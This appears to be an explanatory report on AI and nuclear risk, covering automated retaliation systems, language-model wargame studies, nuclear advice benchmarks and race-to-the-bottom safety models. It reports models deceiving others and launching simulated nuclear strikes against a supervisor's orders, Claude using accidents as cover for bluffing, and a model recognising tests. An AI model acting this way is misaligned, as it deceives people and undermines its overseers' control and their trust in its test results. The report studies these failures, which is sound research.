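
A leader may also give up some control over nuclear weapons deliberately. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. It reportedly works like this:

1. Soviet commanders activate the system.
2. Its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
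3. If they find one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership, and waits a set time for a signal.
4. If no signal arrives, it assumes that the leaders are dead and passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter is only partly automatic, because a person still decides whether to launch. It was also meant to be stabilizing, since leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could take more time over an ambiguous warning. But it made an accident more likely to lead to nuclear war, because one explosion at a command center could both trigger the sensors and cut the link. Russian officials described the system as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

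The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own, because new missiles leave less time to respond. Depp and Scharre reply that it would be safer to make American second-strike forces harder to destroy. They seem right, because forces that could survive an attack would give leaders the same extra time without adding the risk of a mistaken automatic launch.

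Perimeter was a form of insurance, so it could work in secret. A leader could also use automation to threaten a rival, but the rival would have to know about it. The idea comes from Schelling, who asked how a state could use nuclear weapons to threaten another state that could destroy it in return. Such a threat is hard to believe because a deliberate attack would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together on a mountain, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, and the other may give in before somebody slips.

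Suppose a government values a disputed island at 1 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It would do better to give up the island once keeping it adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of war. A rival can exploit this by threatening to raise the risk above that level. But the rival would face the same risk, so the threat works only if it is more willing to bear that risk, or can convince the government that it is. One way to convince the government is to give up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. A computer set to launch automatically might have the same effect, because the prospect of retaliation would not deter it.

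### Do people believe an automated threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in three experiments in the United Kingdom. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

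In one version, Putin still decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help to cross it anyway.

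The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public, each of whom read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It dropped the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024 the researchers gave the milder wording to 117 members of Parliament. With so few people available, each MP read both versions, in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated:

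| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% were strongly opposed, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No statistically significant difference | Higher |
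| 117 MPs | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Oddly, MPs were more willing to back down when a computer was involved, although they did not think Russia was more likely to carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that retreat would be easier to justify to voters because the machine was unprecedented.

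These experiments are good evidence that automation can make a threat more frightening, but weaker evidence that a state would gain much from automating its threats. In the first experiment, 42% to 47% of participants still supported crossing the line, depending on the version. In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirmed that the system was on. Convincing a rival of this would be the hardest problem for a real leader, because anyone making such a threat would want a secret off switch and the rival would suspect that one existed.

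If the system acts on warning data without a human check, every false alarm leads to a nuclear attack. At a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days during a crisis, leaving the system on for 30 days would carry about a 3% risk of accidental nuclear war. That risk is part of what makes the threat useful to a leader who wants to frighten a rival. The leader has chosen to give up control over the launch, and the software may work exactly as its designers intended.

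*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same researchers, notes that Perimeter was fundamentally defensive and warns that a state could use a similar system to protect an invasion. The paper does not recommend that any country build one.

### Would a leader delegate the launch?

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It notes that enemies could manipulate an AI system's input and that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war, but its main argument is political. National leaders are very confident in their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch.

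Militaries also need AI less in nuclear war than in conventional war, according to the commentary. AI is useful for finding thousands of moving targets, as American forces did in the 2026 war with Iran, whereas nuclear planners usually choose large targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. That finding is suggestive, but a military might well keep such a project out of its published requests.

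The political argument is persuasive in ordinary times, but less so for a leader who expects to die in the first strike. Perimeter existed to pass authority to a junior officer in that situation, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances. These leaders delegated to people, which is a smaller step than delegating to software. But Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in many crisis games designed by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, players who feared a breakdown of command wanted to automate their nuclear launch completely. The games were short and stressful, and players did not have to explain how such a system would work, so the results are evidence of a temptation to automate more than of a plan to do it.

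The commentary does argue that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. One reason is that new gliding missiles use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around sensors, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. This weakens the commentary's otherwise reassuring argument, because a president with eight minutes may keep full authority to launch and still have no time to question what the warning software reports.

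### What researchers want governments to do

Researchers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though he expected it to spread through nearby systems. Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Three months later the Arms Control Association described the United States, China and Russia as racing to integrate AI into conventional and nuclear command systems.

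Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Su and colleagues explain that China uses the term NC3 mainly for software and technical systems, while the American definition covers a much wider infrastructure. Two governments could therefore promise human control over nuclear decisions and mean different things. Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilizing. Lin is doubtful about formal limits, because a government could deceive even on-site inspectors about what its code does.

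Lin puts more hope in self-restraint. An AI application is less risky if its mistakes have small consequences, companies already use something similar, and people have time to review its output and a way to check whether it was right. It is also less risky if the rest of the system works without it and people can limit the damage when it fails. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Software that decides whether an attack is under way does badly on them, because leaders have only minutes to check its output and might not learn whether it was right until warheads land or fail to arrive.

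The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organization, wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These regular, independent reviews examine how nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Few people have the knowledge to conduct the new reviews, because AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

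A country can conduct such a review without trusting its rivals or showing them anything, which avoids the verification problem that concerns Lin. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, also recommends stricter approval for systems close to nuclear weapons, and logs that investigators can audit. A review of how data from a training exercise could reach a live warning computer might have prevented the false alarm of 1979. With AI, however, the findings may change whenever developers retrain the model, so a military that updates its software every few months would have to repeat the review almost as often.

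## What language models do in simulated crises

A military that doesn't let AI order a nuclear launch may still use language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, to summarize intelligence or draft options for a leader. Nobody has seen how these models perform in a real nuclear crisis. Researchers have instead had them play national leaders in simulated crises, or asked them to choose from a list of responses.

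*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which five language models ran invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a war. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

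Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a longer game in which players could bluff and build reputations. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries resemble the superpowers of about 1960. One has 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other has 347 but a much larger army.

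Each turn works like this:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own judgment.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It chooses a public signal of what it will do and a private action, which can differ from the signal.
4. The game reveals both actions at once and gives territory to the side that escalated further. A big enough lead wins the game.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The nuclear actions began with an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Every action from that level up carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the game replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. The game revealed the accident only to the side that had it.

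The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation, including by accident:

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, including ones as minor as proposing a ceasefire, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action the models chose was returning their forces to where they had started, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

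The rules and scenarios make this less surprising. A side that conceded while its opponent escalated would lose territory, and according to the briefings, backing down would bring disaster. In one scenario, both sides were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." Gemini, playing this scenario, made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in the tournament.

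GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that the model learned restraint in training, and that this restraint failed once defeat was certain. Payne also acknowledges that the deadline may not have caused the difference, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios, some of which threatened the player's country with destruction.

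### How signals became strikes

Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The university's press release used this figure in its headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Other headlines were about strikes, including Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

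The journalists were not solely to blame for confusing nuclear signaling with nuclear strikes. Payne's paper gives the figure of 95% twice, once for mutual signaling and once for games with "tactical nuclear use". In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne also called nuclear use "near-universal".

The second 95% overstates nuclear use because it counts every action from a tactical strike upward, including two that are only threats: targeting the enemy's cities while demanding surrender, and giving a final warning. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in those games, the share of games with nuclear use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81%. This is still very high, but almost all of these attacks were limited rather than aimed at cities.

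Counting by game also makes rare choices look common. According to an online critic of the study, even the most aggressive model acted at the tactical level or above on only about 11% of its turns. Games lasted roughly 16 turns on average, and a model that acted at that level at random on 11% of turns would do so at least once in about 85% of games of that length.

### Accidents that could only escalate

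The same critic objected that accidents in the game could only make an action more severe. A real malfunction can also stop a missile from launching or an order from arriving.

The accident rule produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the game turned both into attacks on cities. Payne reports this clearly, but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to wage all-out nuclear war and contrasts it with Claude, which never did.

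Neither model chose all-out war, so the contrast may be luck. Claude reached the threat against cities, two steps below all-out war, ten times. If each threat carried a 10% risk of an accident, and an accident was equally likely to add one, two or three steps, each threat would have had about a 6.7% chance of becoming all-out war. There would have been only about a 50% chance that all ten stayed below that level.

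The objection matters much less for the other results. Accidents may have raised the number of tactical strikes somewhat, but Payne also counts 28 turns on which a model itself chose the tactical level or above and the game continued. Accidents also could not have prevented a model from offering a concession on another turn.

Accidents, in which a model's action went further than it chose, occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The game privately informed the model when this happened and prompted it to consider telling the other side, but no model told its opponent that an accident was unintended. Claude wrote that one of its accidents "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

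The opponents treated accidents as deliberate, the way the rival might treat the shot in the strait. Payne regards this as a known human error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character instead of their circumstances.

In this game, though, an opponent that saw Claude exceed its public signal would usually have been right to think Claude meant it. At middle levels of escalation, Claude went beyond its signal on 70% of its moves, while the risk of an accident was never more than 15%. The opponent would also have had little reason to believe an apology from a player that bluffed so often.

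### The same question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked simpler questions on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Scale AI said in its announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The benchmark's purpose was to learn how a model might influence the people who do.

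The benchmark has 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising, and in some versions they added that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

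The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached the tactical level in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. In the benchmark it gave one piece of advice and no score was kept, whereas in Payne's game it played a leader trying to win a contest over many turns. The results are compatible, but knowing one would not have been enough to predict the other.

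The models also often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers introduced some of this variation deliberately, by using a setting that makes answers partly random and shuffling the order of the options. But many people would encounter the same randomness in ordinary use.

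Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it is asked a certain question. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An officer who does not compare answers with the others may assume that the model would give the same answer every time.

More consistent models were not always more cautious. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and chose "no escalation" most often (58%), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

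Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would be. The fixed list of options also left out responses a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

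### Disposition, role or wording

A model may recommend a nuclear threat because it tends to recommend threats in most situations, because it is playing the leader it was told to be, or because it is reacting to a detail of the prompt's wording. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing the situation, the role or the wording one at a time.

There is good evidence that models have their own tendencies. On the benchmark's escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain. In Payne's tournament, each model kept its style whichever country it played. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the models' shared aggression to their training texts. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they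 are to use nuclear weapons.

But a tendency in one area may not carry over to another. Jensen and colleagues found that Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

The models' answers also depend on which country they are assigned. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect accurate knowledge of each country's policy, since a quarter of the answers for China in a small sample mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test of foreign-policy decisions in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States, so the effect of the role depends on the questions.

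Models may sometimes repeat a familiar story. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran wargames set in the time of Napoleon, and France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. Payne's game may have encouraged something similar. Its briefing described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

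*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. In the benchmark, adding sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

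The goal may matter more than any of these. League and Dawson, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

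League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They admit they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model and scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. This experiment would be cheap to run and would settle more questions than another tournament between models.

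Other simulations also produced more restraint than Payne's. A commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, reports that the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage, and that nuclear strikes were usually limited.

The evidence suggests that each model responds to crises in a somewhat characteristic way. But its goal, role and instructions can change that response so much that a test in one setting is a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

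Tests of newer models are scarce. Fitoussi (2026) describes an informal one in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. Models were told that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians, and that destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test used a single scenario and conventional weapons, but it suggests that closely related models from one developer can behave differently.

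### Which argument do the results support?

The experiments give the escalation argument some support. Models playing leaders can misread accidents, and models advising leaders can change their answers between runs. But models played both sides in Payne's game, while the escalation argument is mostly about human leaders misreading a machine. The game also had no clock, so it did not test whether speed causes escalation. Most of the nuclear strikes were deliberate escalation, because a model chose them from a description that made clear what they were.

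The evidence for the misalignment argument is weaker than descriptions of deceptive, warlike AI suggest. Claude misled its opponent, but the game's format encouraged bluffing by requiring both a public signal and a private action. Bluffing an enemy for one's own side is different from deceiving the people in charge of the system. A model that escalates to win a contest may also be following its instructions.

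GPT-5.2's restraint comes closer to misalignment. In games without a deadline, it kept holding back as it lost, and it listed "avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment" as part of its objective. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter. A government that wanted to win at any cost would say that the model was pursuing the wrong goal, while OpenAI might say that it was behaving as intended.

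League and Dawson's result is relevant to both arguments. An order to resolve a dispute on one's own terms leaves out how much destruction is acceptable, much as the formula for the radar classifier left out the harm of killing a crew. The players pursued the stated goal competently, with terrible results. If further tests confirm this, a military could reduce the danger by writing better instructions, but it would have to anticipate everything that matters.

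Disobedience would be more direct evidence of misalignment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models. Some of them deceived others without being told to and launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Safety researchers worry about this kind of failure, in which a supervisor loses control over a nuclear strike. But disobeying one order does not show that a model has a lasting goal or seeks power. Tests of deception and resistance to shutdown are a more direct way to check for those.

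Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that wargames are useful for exposing failures in models that might influence decisions, but cannot establish that a model is safe to use. The results so far support this view. GPT-5.2 would have fairly easily passed a test made up only of Payne's open-ended games, but it used or threatened nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

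## Competition and the pressure to cut safety testing

A military would have to test a language model in many kinds of crisis to learn how it behaves with and without a deadline, and this takes time. Security analysts and AI safety researchers both expect competition to shorten the testing, because each military fears that its rival will not wait.

Suppose the navy in the strait needs another year to test its uncrewed vessels and learns that its rival will deploy similar ones in six months. If the navy waits, it may spend six months facing vessels it cannot match. If it deploys early, the rival has a reason to deploy sooner too. Both could end up with poorly tested vessels and no advantage over the other.

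### The security version

*Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, is subtitled "Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority". The subtitle refers to militaries losing control of their own technology. Danzig accepts that superiority helps deter attacks, but points out that deterrence does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly, often to states that spend less on safety. An American lead may therefore be followed by more accidents, including foreign ones that harm Americans.

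Danzig expected the United States to lose control of technologies it creates a number of times, and thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk. He recommended planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and designing systems that recover well from failure. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their technology, for example through agreed reporting systems and common contingency plans. Such help would be hard to accept for weapons that those opponents might use against American forces.

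Scharre put more weight on perception. In "Killer Apps" (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the real danger for a country is that belief in a race will make everyone rush, not that the country will fall behind. For example, the first government to deploy an AI system that can hack into rivals' networks without detection would gain a great deal. A government developing such a system may therefore cut its own tests short if it suspects that a rival is building one too, even if the rival has nothing.

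Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, rejected the phrase "arms race". The definition he used requires military spending to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4% or 5%. American military research on AI cost about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of the defense budget. Scharre thought Jervis's security dilemma described the situation better, and warned that officials who talk of an arms race encourage other countries to take shortcuts.

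His main example of a shortcut is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 of the 30. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is good evidence that militaries skip tests under pressure, but not that foreign competition creates the pressure.

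Scharre also answers the objection that militaries are too slow and conservative to rush. A program can be slow overall and still hurry through one stage. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

### The alignment version

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the same fear into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these parts:

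- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum.
- **Safety** is a number each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- **Disaster** depends on the winner's safety. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI works as intended 70% of the time and causes a disaster 30% of the time.
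- **Enmity** measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **The number of teams** can vary.
- **Information** has three settings. Teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of each other. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, it scores 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5). The other team can beat that with any safety below 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30% chance of success instead of a certain loss. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, the gap between their capabilities, so that the other team could win only by taking no precautions at all. At that level the leader wins, but its AI causes a disaster 80% of the time.

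The leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard would have less to gain from a reckless win, so the leader could raise its safety level to 0.4, and the risk of disaster would fall to 60%.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk of disaster before anyone knows how capable the two teams will turn out to be:

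| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to shortcuts, which reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row becomes 80%.

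Learning its own capability can make a team more reckless. Safety matters to a team only if it wins, so a team that knows it is weak loses little by cutting precautions. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead, and so on up to the strongest team. In the first row, a team that knows its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. Even the most capable team possible therefore chooses only 0.5, the same level every team chooses when none knows any team's capability, including its own.

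Learning a rival's capability can lead a team to raise or lower its safety level. In the same row, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 if it knows nothing about its rival. It can raise that level to 0.7 if it learns that the rival's capability is 0.2, but cuts it to 0.1 if it learns that the capability is 0.8.

The zeros in the table depend on the model's assumption that any team can achieve complete safety by accepting a lower score, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a powerful AI system is aligned.

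The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

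When a small lead decides the race, a state can gain a lot by cutting safety slightly, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information about capabilities also does harm in these races, because states that discover they are close have the most reason to cut corners. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information was safer than private information when the decisiveness parameter *m* was below 6, and riskier when it was above 6. Complete ignorance was always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

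The paper illustrates the model with four historical races. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In the space race, openness made the United States hurry too, because the public launch of Sputnik showed it was narrowly behind.

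These cases help explain the mechanism but hardly test it. The authors chose one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, and the missile race was partly a competition to build more of a known weapon, which their model does not describe.

Uncertainty may cause other problems that neither model includes. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period in which nobody can tell how close a rival is to human-level general AI. Governments may miscalculate during that period, so Kreps suggests that faster development could improve strategic stability. In the race models, by contrast, clearer information about a close rival can be a reason to cut safety. A government that knew its rival was far ahead might also act in ways the models leave out, such as sabotaging the rival's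 project.

### What the winner gets

In the security version, the loser is whoever fields a weapon that fails. A navy that rushes faulty vessels to sea may lose them, kill the wrong people or start a war it did not want, while a rival that tested properly has vessels that work. Scharre warns that the winner of a race is also in danger, but mainly because it deployed too early; with enough testing, winning would still be worthwhile.

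*Racing to the Precipice* assigns a disaster a payoff of zero for every team, including the one that finishes first. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and enmity and maximum capability are both 1, each team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI is safe. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. The race halves each team's expected payoff, even though both act rationally.

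This should make agreement attractive, but only to teams that believe the danger is real. A government that thinks misalignment is science fiction sees a race for a prize worth 1, and will not slow down to avoid a disaster it does not expect.

In real military competition, unlike in either picture, both sides usually field their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. The safety the two states choose can fall by half if their precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own capability. Precautions still slow each state down, but they now remove only half as much of the risk.

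Extra time also has different effects in the two versions. Engineers can use it to find and fix ordinary faults. But CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment for national security, points out that improving a misaligned system may make it worse. For example, improving a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things would make it better at finding them.

### The Pentagon's strategy

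In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out an AI strategy that closely resembles the behavior these arguments predict. In a passage headed "Speed Wins", its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment. Because the sentence appears among instructions about adoption rates, "alignment" could conceivably mean agreement between offices, but *Off Target* takes it to be about AI systems.

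Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists testing and certification alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in law. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

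Horowitz argues that militaries want their systems to work, which is a reason to expect more caution. He says difficulty in validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. However, he cites a 2020 study for this, and the 2026 strategy tries to remove such obstacles. He is also writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where caution should be strongest, while the strategy covers the whole department.

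Horowitz's account of when a race to the bottom is likely fits the strategy rather well. If a technology improves slowly, militaries do not trust it enough to deploy it. If it improves fast, its faults may disappear before they do much harm. He argues that the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system whose safety problems researchers have not yet solved.

Still, a strategy shows what leaders want, which may differ from what their organization does. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) described the strategy as the department's third attempt in four years to speed up its use of AI. The repeated attempts may mean that the department's buyers are as slow and careful as Horowitz describes.

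Thirty days is not absurdly short for testing software. If engineers ran 10,000 simulated cases a day for 30 days without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 100,000 such cases. But they would learn little about how it handles cases unlike the ones they simulated, or about a model that behaves differently under test. *Off Target* reports that in some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, up from under 10% for the previous version.

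The working paper accepts that the Pentagon is right to act urgently. It argues that as models become more capable, a lack of trust will limit their military use more than a lack of ability. On this view, a military that neglects alignment to save time may later have powerful models that it does not trust enough to use. The paper also notes that different views of reliability and alignment contributed to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

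### A developer that slowed down

The developers of these models face a similar pressure. CNAS observes that they have a commercial interest in alignment, because customers may not buy models they don't trust. But developers are also competing fiercely for market share, so they find it hard to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to problems that may only appear later.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to steal the model. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more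 capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident led to the decision.

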